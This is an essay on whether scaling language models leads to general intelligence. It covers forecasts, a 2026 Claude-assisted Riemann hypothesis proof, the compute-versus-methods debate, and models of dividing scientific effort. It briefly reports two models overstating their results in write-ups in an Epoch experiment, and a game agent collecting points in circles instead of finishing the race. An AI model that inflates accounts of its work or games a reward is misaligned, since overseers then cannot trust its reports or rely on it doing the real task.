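Scaling's critics were not alone in making bad predictions, which makes their misses harder to hold against them. Jessica Taylor, who collects and grades public forecasts each year, found in *2025 in AI predictions* that most forecasts about 2025 had overestimated progress.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Taylor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI "smarter than any single human" in 2025 | Mostly false |
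| Aidan McLau, 2024 | 60% chance that an OpenAI o-series model solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 | False |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | False |
| An anonymous user of X, 2025 | 75% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year | False: the best score she lists is 37.2% |

Taylor warns that she used a convenience sample, and that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make bold public forecasts about the next year. Businesses also had a reason to make bold forecasts. Early in 2025, the head of Salesforce promised a "digital labor revolution" of AI agents worth trillions of dollars. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes one such agent that spent fourteen minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

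Some of these forecasts were premature rather than baseless. A different company's model helped solve the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, in November 2026. Herbert Simon's predictions were also premature, but by decades, compared with eleven months for McLau.

Cautious people with no product to sell erred in the other direction, by expecting too little progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard, solving five of the six problems. One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes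 happen. But the superforecasters did poorly on other AI benchmarks too. Across four of them, they had given the actual outcomes an average probability of under 10%.

Taylor made the same kind of error. In 2023 she thought models would probably still fail at an easy puzzle like one she had devised, a twenty-word sequence with particular repetitions. She later marked herself wrong and said she had underestimated reasoning models.

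Few people on any side have kept such records. Epoch AI, a research group, noted in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that AI papers routinely open by calling progress fast, but hardly anyone states how fast it was or whether people predicted it. For a survey about 2025, AI Digest collected forecasts in advance so that nobody could rewrite them afterwards.

The misses have a rough pattern. The forecasters underestimated AI performance on an olympiad, where a marker can judge each proof. The optimists' predictions were furthest off for whole jobs and general intelligence, where success is harder to define. Humanity's Last Exam is an exception, because the forecast was too high even though the benchmark has definite answers. Still, the pattern matches the evidence on where models remain weak.

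### Which limits remain

At the start of 2025, Marcus still listed reasoning among the weaknesses that he had pointed out for over twenty years and that current techniques had not fixed. In mathematics, that is no longer tenable, and anyone who said that LLM-based systems could not reason through difficult problems was wrong. Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. The best score was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores no longer distinguish the best models.

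The critics have better evidence on tasks where nobody can write the marking scheme in advance. In October 2026 Epoch published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a new way of training AI. Epoch chose a recent method that human researchers had devised and that two models had not seen, then let the models run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups, the sort of unreliability that Marcus had said would continue.

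The test was hard because Epoch chose a human method that had worked. Most ideas that researchers try do not work, and most researchers with the same budget would probably not have found this one either. The two models' results fell well short of that method's, but this doesn't show how the models compare with an ordinary researcher. The test also covered only one method. Two newer models did better, though they didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so their scores can't show whether they could have invented it.

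In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. RLVR is an obvious explanation, because it helps most where a program can check the answers and least with questions such as which experiment is worth running. Marcus had guessed at much the same division in the low-confidence part of his list.

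Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. The chasm can widen even while abilities on both sides of it improve. It is a problem for the strong scaling hypothesis, because general intelligence would have to include judgement about open-ended work. But it doesn't support the older claims that LLMs only recombine their training text, or that they can never learn what happens to an object on a moving table.

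Nobody yet knows whether developers will close the gap with more of the same training, with new methods, or not at all. A fair test would repeat Epoch's experiment with a training method discovered after the newest models were trained, and include a group of human researchers with the same budget.

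## When the field adopts its critics' ideas

The systems that solved research-level mathematics problems in 2026 differed from GPT-3 in more than size. From 2024, developers also changed how they trained models, how long a model worked on an answer and which other programs it could use. Some of these changes resemble what critics had been asking for, so both sides now cite the same successes as proof that they were right.

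### What developers added

Early chatbots started answering immediately, but a reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, sometimes running to thousands of words, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI's o1 learned to do this through reinforcement learning, and OpenAI published a chart showing how the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose with computing power. The chart's horizontal axis has no numbers, so the figures here are estimates. A hundredfold increase in computing power at answer time raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, and a hundredfold increase during reinforcement learning raised it from roughly 33% to 66%. Within that range, each tenfold increase added about 30 points in the first case and 17 in the second. The new methods therefore also turned computing power into better results, with the same kind of diminishing returns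 as before.

Other additions were ordinary software. With code execution, a model writes a program, an interpreter runs it, and the output goes back to the model as text. Proof checkers do something similar for mathematics. In Lean, the most widely used one, people or models write every definition, theorem and proof in an exact language. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules. Lean can fill in small steps automatically, but it does not plan difficult proofs.

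### Who can claim the tools

Interpreters and proof checkers manipulate symbols according to exact rules, as the programs of the 1960s did. Marcus thinks this settles the matter. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he wrote that "Neurosymbolic AI is quietly winning" after powerful people in machine learning had spent decades trying to keep it down. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, by Belle and Marcus, makes the case more formally, arguing that large neural networks still have trouble reasoning reliably with symbols. Marcus has a point if models do better when they can hand such work to a program built for it.

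Some readers accuse him of retreating from "LLMs are the wrong approach" to "LLMs need a code interpreter", which is only partly fair. In 2018 he wrote that researchers did not need to abandon deep learning, only to treat it as one tool among many, and he later said on X that he does not regard the companies' use of symbolic tools as a failure. But his definition of "neurosymbolic" is very broad. If it covers any neural network attached to a conventional program, it includes a chatbot with a calculator, and the prediction that such systems would win could hardly have failed.

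Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes the opposing view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He grants that AI companies use many methods, but argues that these are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a predictor on a very large body of data. On this view, an interpreter is like a physicist's calculator, which gets no credit for the theory.

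The Tower of Hanoi fits both accounts. Models that failed to list thousands of moves could write a short program to print them. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus returns to Apple's paper and takes the failure as evidence that LLMs are no substitute for conventional algorithms. But in this case an LLM wrote the algorithm, which an interpreter could have run sixty years ago but still could not write.

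Marcus is right that a reliable system may have to contain exact tools, such as interpreters. But interpreters changed little between 2020 and 2026, while the networks that used them changed enormously, so the improvement came mainly from learning. Kambhampati arguably deserves more credit than Marcus because he asked for a more specific design, in which a language model proposes answers and an outside program checks them.

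### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of how many primes are below n, and the hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than √n. Below one million, for example, the estimate is about 78,627 and the true number is 78,498, so the error is 129, compared with a √n of 1,000.

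On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces much of the announcement in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Its timeline runs from 6 October, with a related result from OpenAI, to 16 November. Alpöge wrote that he had combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the real problem that resembled it. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

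The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's proof of an easier, related problem. Stepanov's argument counts how many times over a function is zero at the same point, which mathematicians call multiplicity. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity. Claude proposed a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates a little of the missing multiplicity. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts. Alpöge expected that step alone to astonish other mathematicians.

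Alpöge and Claude then released the whole argument as about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, supplied definitions and theorems for the proof to build on. It also already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, so nobody had to trust Alpöge's wording of it.

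So Lean made it possible to know that the proof was right, since nobody could have read 17 million lines. It is less clear how much Lean helped Claude find the proof. Claude's earlier result in the same area of mathematics, which Anthropic described in August, was put into Lean after the discovery, while two mathematicians were examining the argument. But Lean's error messages may have helped Claude repair the longer proof as it went, and Lean may also have supplied rewards during Claude's training. Mathematicians could already use Lean and Mathlib without Claude, and had not proved the hypothesis. Nobody has tested whether Claude could find the proof without Lean.

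### How Marcus and Aaronson read it

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, published two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were misreading it. He wrote that an exceptional mathematician had guided the work, and that it had relied on Lean, which he calls a symbolic system, and on Mathlib, for which people had written more than two million lines. Medicine and business, he argued, have nothing comparable. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, an amazing use of brute force that did not carry over to much else.

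He is probably right about the human guidance here. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) could not say how much of Alpöge's success came from skill and how much from better models and more computing power, but thought it was "surely some of both". AI mathematics does not always need so much help, though. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the newsletter writer Leo Torres (2026) reports that *Quanta Magazine* contrasted Alpöge's months of work with the several hundred results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Marcus (2026) objected at the time, in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, that OpenAI had not disclosed its method, so outsiders could not tell whether the results were a step toward AGI or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data. The complaint was fair, but it also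 means that the October results don't establish his own explanation.

The "brute force" description has become harder to defend. Marcus cited the proof's 250,000 pages as evidence that it was inelegant. Three days after he wrote, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and a more readable one of 300,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter version passed every check. The comparison to Deep Blue is also weak because IBM built that machine to play chess, using custom chips, while programmers use Claude every day for work unrelated to prime numbers.

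The computer scientist Scott Aaronson drew nearly the opposite conclusion. His title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), is a joke about people who say that LLMs only recombine text. He bet that the proof would stand because no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed a retraction, while several without one had. He also expected mathematicians to need years to work out the ideas for themselves. The result does count heavily against the parrot description. But Aaronson was confident in the proof because a symbolic checker had verified it, so his post also shows why Marcus thinks such tools matter.

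Marcus's most useful point is that the method will work only where results can be tested. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of AI, as similarly saying that it should generalise to "anything you can definitely test". They disagree about how much can be tested. Marcus sees mathematics as unusual in this respect, whereas Yudkowsky includes the work of making AI better, since a program can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error. Epoch's experiment, in which two models failed to match a human training method, is some evidence for Marcus, though the difficulty there was finding the idea, not testing it.

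Mathematicians have also argued about credit. According to Persiflage, Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. Persiflage disagreed, and at first suggested that Alpöge had "discovered" the proof, like someone taking the right book from an infinite library. He later accepted that this made Alpöge sound too passive, and admitted he did not know how to judge the achievement. Experts are unlikely to divide credit neatly between two schools of AI if they cannot divide it between a mathematician and a model.

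The proof tests the scaling hypothesis less directly than either camp suggests. The strong version of the hypothesis holds that existing methods are sufficient for general intelligence. One theorem cannot confirm that, and a system with new training methods and a proof checker is not a pure test of it. The result is quite consistent with the weak version, which allows for a few new ideas.

### Computing power or better methods

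Better evidence on what drove the gains comes from the companies' own measurements. In November 2026 Pachocki published the prediction errors of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model only learns to predict text. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists errors of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI testing organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The error fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

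The data in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) support the title's conclusion. They also show more than three years of slow progress, so people who found the returns from larger pretraining disappointing in 2024 and 2025 were describing a real slowdown. But the graph plots error against date, not computing power, so it cannot show whether bigger training runs or better methods caused the sudden improvement.

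Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he objected that prediction error misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Some of his figures, as summarized in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), illustrate this. The capability index combines results from many tests.

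| OpenAI model | Prediction error after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of the four, and it gained 10 points over GPT-4o. The reasoning models o1 and o3 gained 15.5 and 22 points with almost no improvement in prediction. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal prediction errors but scored 130, 133 and 140. These figures are evidence against the version of the strong hypothesis common around 2022, that predicting more text with larger networks would be enough. They do not favour symbolic methods over learning, because reinforcement learning is also a form of learning.

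Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, a threshold only about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR researcher who likewise sees more efficient use of computing power as a very large part of the recent acceleration.

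This counts against the view that existing methods needed only more hardware, and Kaplan is hardly an opponent of that view. The implications for the weak hypothesis are less clear, because its supporters never specified whether hundreds of small improvements count as "a few new ideas" or as existing methods. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, presumably because researchers need it to find out which improvements work.

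Ilya Sutskever had said something similar in late 2025. According to Transformer, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His remark carries some weight because he was among the first to bet on scaling. But he also runs a company with far less computing power than the largest laboratories, which gives him a reason to hope that ideas will matter more. He was rejecting the strong hypothesis, but his remark is consistent with the weak one.

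In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, Marcus took such statements as vindication and listed a conference talk by Rich Sutton among the signs that the field was coming round. Sutton is an odd ally because, although he criticises LLMs, he told *Nature* that the bitter lesson "still applies to today's AI" and that adding a symbolic, hand-crafted element is "probably a mistake". These positions are consistent, since he thinks that general learning will win and that imitating human text is not general enough. Of everything developers added after 2023, RLVR comes closest to what he wanted, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts. But the model still starts from human writing, and people still choose the tasks and build the checkers.

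### Does a new paradigm mean a long wait?

Some people draw a reassuring conclusion from the critics' case:

1. LLMs cannot become AGI.
2. AGI therefore needs a new paradigm.
3. New paradigms take a long time to arrive.
4. AGI is therefore far off.

Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, accepts the first two steps for the sake of argument and attacks the third. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. In its simplest form, the chance that it ends within the next s years is

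P = s / (t + s).

The transformer, the design behind LLMs, was nine years old in 2026. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010. The formula gives these waiting times for an advance of the same size:

| Advance as big as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 16 years | about 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

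A 25% chance within three to five years is too high to dismiss, and Alexander thinks it may be too low, since there are far more AI researchers than before and AI is starting to help them. He also expects a new paradigm to catch up quickly. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the large computers now exist. He predicts that if LLMs stalled, companies would spend a few months trying the alternatives they already had, and progress would resume.

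The best reply is that the next paradigm may not be sufficient for AGI. The table gives only the chance of some advance as big as the transformer. If one such advance in three would be sufficient, the 25% chance falls to about 8%. Alexander's own list of landmarks also includes a gap of 43 years, from the multilayer perceptron in 1967 to modern deep learning. Someone who applied his formula in 1976 would have expected an even chance of the next landmark by 1985. The formula gives a wait this long a probability of about 21%, but nobody can use it to tell in advance whether a wait will be long or short.

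Alternatives also weren't always available when researchers needed them. Widrow's group tried for years to train networks with two adjustable layers and never succeeded. Today's companies have far more people and money, but computers alone will not help a new approach that needs data nobody has collected. LeCun hopes only to be convinced within five years that his approach is on a good path.

Even so, Alexander has refuted the usual version of the argument. The claim that LLMs are not enough doesn't imply a date for AGI, so a reader who accepts everything LeCun says about LLMs should still be very unsure when it will come.

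### What would count as success for the rivals

AMI Labs, which LeCun founded after leaving Meta, is betting on a design called Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). An LLM predicts the next word, and a video generator predicts pixels. JEPA compresses its input into an abstract summary and predicts how the summary will change, so it doesn't have to predict details like every leaf on a tree. A second system would use these predictions to compare possible actions before taking one. Meta's V-JEPA 2, an early version, let a robot move unfamiliar objects on command.

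Some experimental evidence supports building world models. A transformer predicted driving directions in New York almost flawlessly, although its internal map of the city included streets that could not exist. But the data AMI Labs needs, such as first-person video of everyday tasks, is so scarce that companies pay people to film themselves doing laundry. The head of Odyssey, which also makes world models, compares the current ones to GPT-2. LeCun's case would be stronger if a robot built on a world model learned new household tasks from much less experience than one built on an LLM, with similar computing power. Equal performance from the LLM-based robot would seriously weaken his main argument for a different design.

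David Silver, a former student of Sutton's who led the work on AlphaZero, has a more radical plan at Ineffable Intelligence. He wants to build a system that learns entirely from its own experience, without imitating human data. AlphaZero did this in chess, where the rules determine the winner. Most real-world tasks have no such clear measure of success, and a badly chosen one can be worse than none. In an early OpenAI experiment, an agent rewarded for points in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting them and never finished the race. Another superhuman game player would therefore add little evidence for Silver's approach. A system that worked out a body of useful mathematics or science without ever seeing human proofs or scientific papers would be much stronger evidence, especially in an area where nobody had written a program to check the results.

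Unreasonable Labs, a neurosymbolic firm, combines a language model with an explicit network of concepts that the system can revise as it works. Its co-founder Yuan Cao compares an LLM to a net that always has small holes, however tightly it is woven. According to the company, its system invented a strong, light and flexible sheet with a layered structure like a butterfly's wing. Two journalists at Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and got what looked to them like a similar design. Scientists had also been publishing on such structures for decades. A convincing test would run the same language model with and without the symbolic part, using the same amount of computing power, and have independent laboratories build the designs. It should also use a field that has no equivalent of Mathlib, because nobody now disputes that exact tools help in mathematics.

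## What a stubborn minority is worth to a field

Most of these rival programmes will probably fail, but AI research may still benefit from having some people work on them. Philosophers have built simple mathematical models of when a field gains from people who are probably wrong. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, thought a field should sometimes be "grateful to the stubborn minority who continue to advocate problematic ideas", even if everyone could reasonably agree that the ideas were inferior.

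He imagined the chemists of 1787 choosing between the old theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. Just before noon on 23 April, the evidence favours phlogiston by 51% to 49%. At noon Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the figures. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all work on phlogiston until the news spreads, then all switch to Lavoisier's chemistry. Each chemist has behaved sensibly, but nobody in charge of the whole field would assign every chemist to one theory when the evidence was so close.

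The distinction between believing an idea and working on it does not remove the problem by itself. Kitcher argued that a chemist who only wants to find the truth for herself should work on the likelier theory as well as believe it. Working on the less likely theory makes sense only when she considers what her colleagues are already doing.

### A hundred researchers and two approaches

Kitcher's model gives each approach a chance of success that depends on how many people work on it. The chance rises with each new person, but levels off at a ceiling that no amount of effort can exceed. In an invented example with 100 researchers, n of them work on approach A and m on approach B:

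p_A = 0.8n / (n + 20)

p_B = 0.3m / (m + 5)

A is clearly the better bet, because its chance of success has a ceiling of 80%, compared with 30% for B. But B needs only five people to get halfway to its ceiling, while A needs twenty. If all 100 people join A, the chance of success is 0.8 × 100 / 120, or 66.7%.

Now move 17 people to B, and suppose that the two approaches succeed or fail independently:

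- A, with 83 people, succeeds with probability 0.8 × 83 / 103 = 64.5%.
- B, with 17 people, succeeds with probability 0.3 × 17 / 22 = 23.2%.
- Both fail with probability 0.355 × 0.768 = 27.3%, so at least one succeeds 72.7% of the time.

No other split does better. The last 17 people on A would add only 2.2 percentage points to its chance of success, because A is already crowded. If they work on B instead, there is about an 8.2% chance that B succeeds and A fails. Having them on B therefore raises the field's overall chance of success by about six points, even though the minority will probably fail and will make no difference in eleven cases out of twelve.

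The gain is smaller if the approaches tend to fail together. Two kinds of neural network, for example, might both need data that nobody has collected. Suppose that with probability r the approaches are so alike that B never succeeds where A fails, and that otherwise they are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is then

P = p_A + (1 − r) × p_B × (1 − p_A).

| r | Best number on B | Chance that at least one succeeds |
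|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 72.7% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 68.9% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 66.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 66.7% |

A minority is worth more if its approach would fail for different reasons from the majority's. If a symbolic program and a new kind of neural network were equally likely to succeed, the symbolic program would be better insurance against the failure of LLMs. Kitcher simplified his calculations by assuming that the two methods could never both succeed, which makes the minority more valuable than it would be if their chances of success were independent.

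He also worked out how unlikely a theory can be before a field should stop dividing its effort. Suppose that one of two theories is true, with probabilities q₁ for the favoured theory and q₂ for its rival. If everyone works on the favoured theory, the field gains an amount u₁ if it is true and loses the same amount if it is false, so the average gain is (q₁ − q₂)u₁. If the field gives both theories a proper chance, it gains a smaller amount, u₂, whenever the true one overcomes its current difficulties. Call the probability of that p. Dividing the work is better when

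p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁.

If p is 0.5 and u₂ is 70% of u₁, for instance, the field should divide its effort until the favoured theory is 67.5% likely. Past that point, the field loses more than it gains by having a large group work on the rival, but it loses very little to a single holdout. Kitcher thought Joseph Priestley was probably unreasonable to defend phlogiston for as long as he did, but that his persistence was no bad thing for chemistry.

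### Prizes for being first

Individual researchers may have little reason to join B, since anyone who wants to be on the winning side should choose A. Kitcher argued that ambition can help. Suppose that each successful approach brings one prize, and that everyone working on it is equally likely to win. With all 100 researchers on A, each has a 0.67% chance of a prize, while the first to move to B has a 5% chance. People keep moving until nobody can gain by switching, which happens with 71 on A and 29 on B. At least one approach then succeeds 72.0% of the time, so a field of prize-seekers does better than one in which everyone chooses the more promising approach.

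Scientific prizes usually go to whoever makes a discovery first, and those who come second get little. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explained this custom as a way to spread researchers across different programmes to society's benefit. The custom suits problems where a second success adds little, such as finding the structure of a molecule.

The invented example shows how the custom can help. Suppose that when both approaches succeed, each is equally likely to be first. B now loses more of its expected reward than A does, because A is more likely to succeed as well and take the prize. Some of the people on B therefore go back to A:

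| How researchers choose | On A | On B | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the more promising approach | 100 | 0 | 66.7% |
| Every success earns a prize | 71 | 29 | 72.0% |
| Only the first success earns a prize | 77 | 23 | 72.5% |
| Best possible split | 83 | 17 | 72.7% |

These results depend on researchers knowing each approach's chances and how many people have joined it. Kitcher defended this as an idealisation, since scientists have a rough sense of when an approach is overcrowded. But Michael Weisberg, whose project *Division of Cognitive Labor* examines such models, argued with Ryan Muldoon that even slightly weakening such assumptions can change the results greatly. Strevens later examined how the custom can go wrong in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013).

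Races also affect how well people work. *Race to the Bottom*, by Hill and Stein, presents a model in which the most promising projects attract the most competitors, who rush and produce the worst research. Hill and Stein found support for this in data from structural biology. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that rewarding only the first discovery discourages people from checking it. If many first results are false, a second success is worth much more than the argument for the priority rule assumes.

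Ambition also fails to draw researchers to an approach that needs many people before it produces anything. Suppose B reaches its full 30% with twenty researchers but gains almost nothing from the first few. On a curve Kitcher used for such cases, one person working alone on B has a 0.2% chance of success, so nobody has a reason to go first. Moving one person to B slightly lowers the field's overall chance, but moving twenty raises it to 74.8%. Kitcher suggested that "a certain amount of local autocracy" could help, because the head of a laboratory can take a whole group along. A founder with a billion dollars can also move a whole group.

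### How a well-connected group can give up too soon

In these models people already know how promising each approach is. Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, studied groups that have to find out, in a model he published in 2007 and extended in 2010. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain it with doctors who choose between two drugs. The old drug, A, works for 50% of patients. The new drug, B, works for either 50.1% or 49.9%, and the doctors don't know which. In fact B is better. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in B, and then every round has the same steps:

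1. Doctors who think B is probably better give it to 1,000 patients each. The others give A.
2. The doctors see their own results and those of the colleagues who share results with them.
3. They update their beliefs. If B has had s successes and f failures, each doctor multiplies the odds that B is better by (0.501 / 0.499)^(s − f).

The doctors learn nothing from A's results, because they already know how well it works. If they all switch to A, they stop learning about B and never discover their mistake.

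Suppose that six of ten doctors are 60% confident in B, which means odds of 1.5, and the other four prefer A. The six treat 6,000 patients and should expect about 3,006 successes, but they get only 2,940. Luck this bad or worse occurs about 4.5% of the time. There are 120 more failures than successes, so a doctor who sees all the results ends up with odds of

1.5 × (0.501 / 0.499)^−120 ≈ 0.93,

or 48% confidence. If everyone shares results with everyone else, all six abandon the better drug at once. Now put the doctors in a ring, where each sees only the results of two neighbours. A doctor who sees half of the trials, with a typical share of the bad luck, is still 54% confident and goes on testing B. Later results can then bring the others back.

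In Zollman's simulations, the fully connected groups agreed sooner, but the groups connected in a ring were more often right. His historical example was the ulcer bacterium. In 1954, long before Marshall and Warren, a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there. He had used a stain that shows this bacterium poorly, but the study was large and careful, and most researchers gave up on the bacterial theory for about twenty years. Zollman suggested that they might have found the answer earlier if fewer of them had read Palmer, or if more had refused to believe him.

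John Lykoudis did keep treating ulcers with antibiotics in those years, but he could not get his results published. He was like a doctor in the model who keeps testing B while almost nobody else sees the results.

Zollman also tested stubbornness directly. In the 2010 version, researchers start out as if they had already seen some results. Someone who starts with two imaginary successes and two failures expects an option to work half the time, and lowers that estimate to 29% after three real failures. Someone who starts with 500 of each lowers it only to 49.9%. Zollman raised the imaginary results into the thousands and compared groups of seven. The fully connected group no longer abandoned the better option too soon, and now did better than the ring. In the ring, each person received too little information to overcome such strong beliefs, and many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds.

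Stubbornness and limited communication each helped on their own, but together they kept people from ever agreeing. Zollman concluded that a field needs "transient diversity", a variety of views that lasts long enough to protect good ideas and then ends.

### How often the effect appears

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations over a much wider range of conditions, at least 10,000 times for each. They found that limiting communication helped only when learning was hard because the group was small, each round produced little data, and the options were nearly equal. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when B worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. In a group of 100, with B working 50.1% of the time, the fully connected doctors were right 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on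 average, compared with 20 for the connected group. Researchers would rarely want to wait about a hundred times as long for less than one extra percentage point of accuracy.

These results weaken the case for keeping researchers apart much more than the case for stubborn people. Rosenstock and colleagues thought that when data are scarce, having some people keep investigating both options, or demanding more evidence before anyone drops one, would be better than hiding results. Zollman (2025) surveyed such models and also found no simple relationship between a network's structure and what its members come to believe, because so much depends on the problem they face.

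Another limitation of Zollman's model for AI is that each option has a fixed success rate, so the better option is better from the beginning. Neural networks, however, became much better between 1995 and 2012 because of faster computers and more data. A group in the model that had thoroughly tested both neural networks and support vector machines in 1995 might correctly have chosen the latter and stopped there. Kitcher's model suits the neural-network holdouts better, because in it an approach's value depends on what it might achieve if people work on it.

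### Bias, and people who never change their minds

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's existing beliefs, has similar effects to stubbornness. Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor added it to Zollman's model by letting researchers ignore surprising results from other people. If a researcher thought a result had probability λ, the chance of accepting it was λ^t, where a larger t means more bias. Take a result that seemed only 5% likely:

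| t | Chance of accepting the result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% |

Groups with more of this bias were right more often, though they took longer to agree. Researchers always accepted their own results and had some chance of accepting even the most surprising result from someone else, so everyone eventually agreed. But when Gabriel and O'Connor made researchers discard every result below a certain probability, groups split into permanent camps, and fewer people reached true beliefs as the cutoff became stricter. The bias was helpful as long as strong contrary evidence could still change researchers' minds.

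Even helpful stubbornness may not be the best way to keep ideas alive. In *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, Jingyi Wu and O'Connor compare the options and warn that variety does harm when it delays agreement on a successful theory. They prefer methods such as having a funding body pay different groups to pursue different ideas. The researchers can then respond normally to evidence, and the funder can end the arrangement.

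In 2015, Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner modelled a case worse than stubbornness, in which one agent never updates its beliefs and gets its results from a skewed source, like a company that runs only the kind of trial that favours its drug. The honest researchers treat these results as genuine, and the group never settles on the truth. According to Rosenstock and colleagues, more communication helps in this case. Holman and Bruner also let the researchers choose whom to trust, so they could stop listening to the biased source. But they might also stop listening to an honest dissenter, whose results may look odd to them too.

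This agent is so damaging because its results are skewed. If a doctor in Zollman's model always gave patients B, whatever the evidence, but reported every result honestly, colleagues could still learn the truth. If B were worse, that doctor's patients would suffer and the work would be wasted, but nobody else need be misled.

Researchers can also keep a rival idea alive without dividing into camps if each of them considers more than one theory. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated this with phlogiston and oxygen. Each agent kept separate predictions and a separate degree of support for each theory. When the evidence changed so that burning things gained weight instead of losing it, these agents went through a period of doubt and then switched to oxygen. Agents with a single set of beliefs only adjusted the numbers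 in those beliefs.

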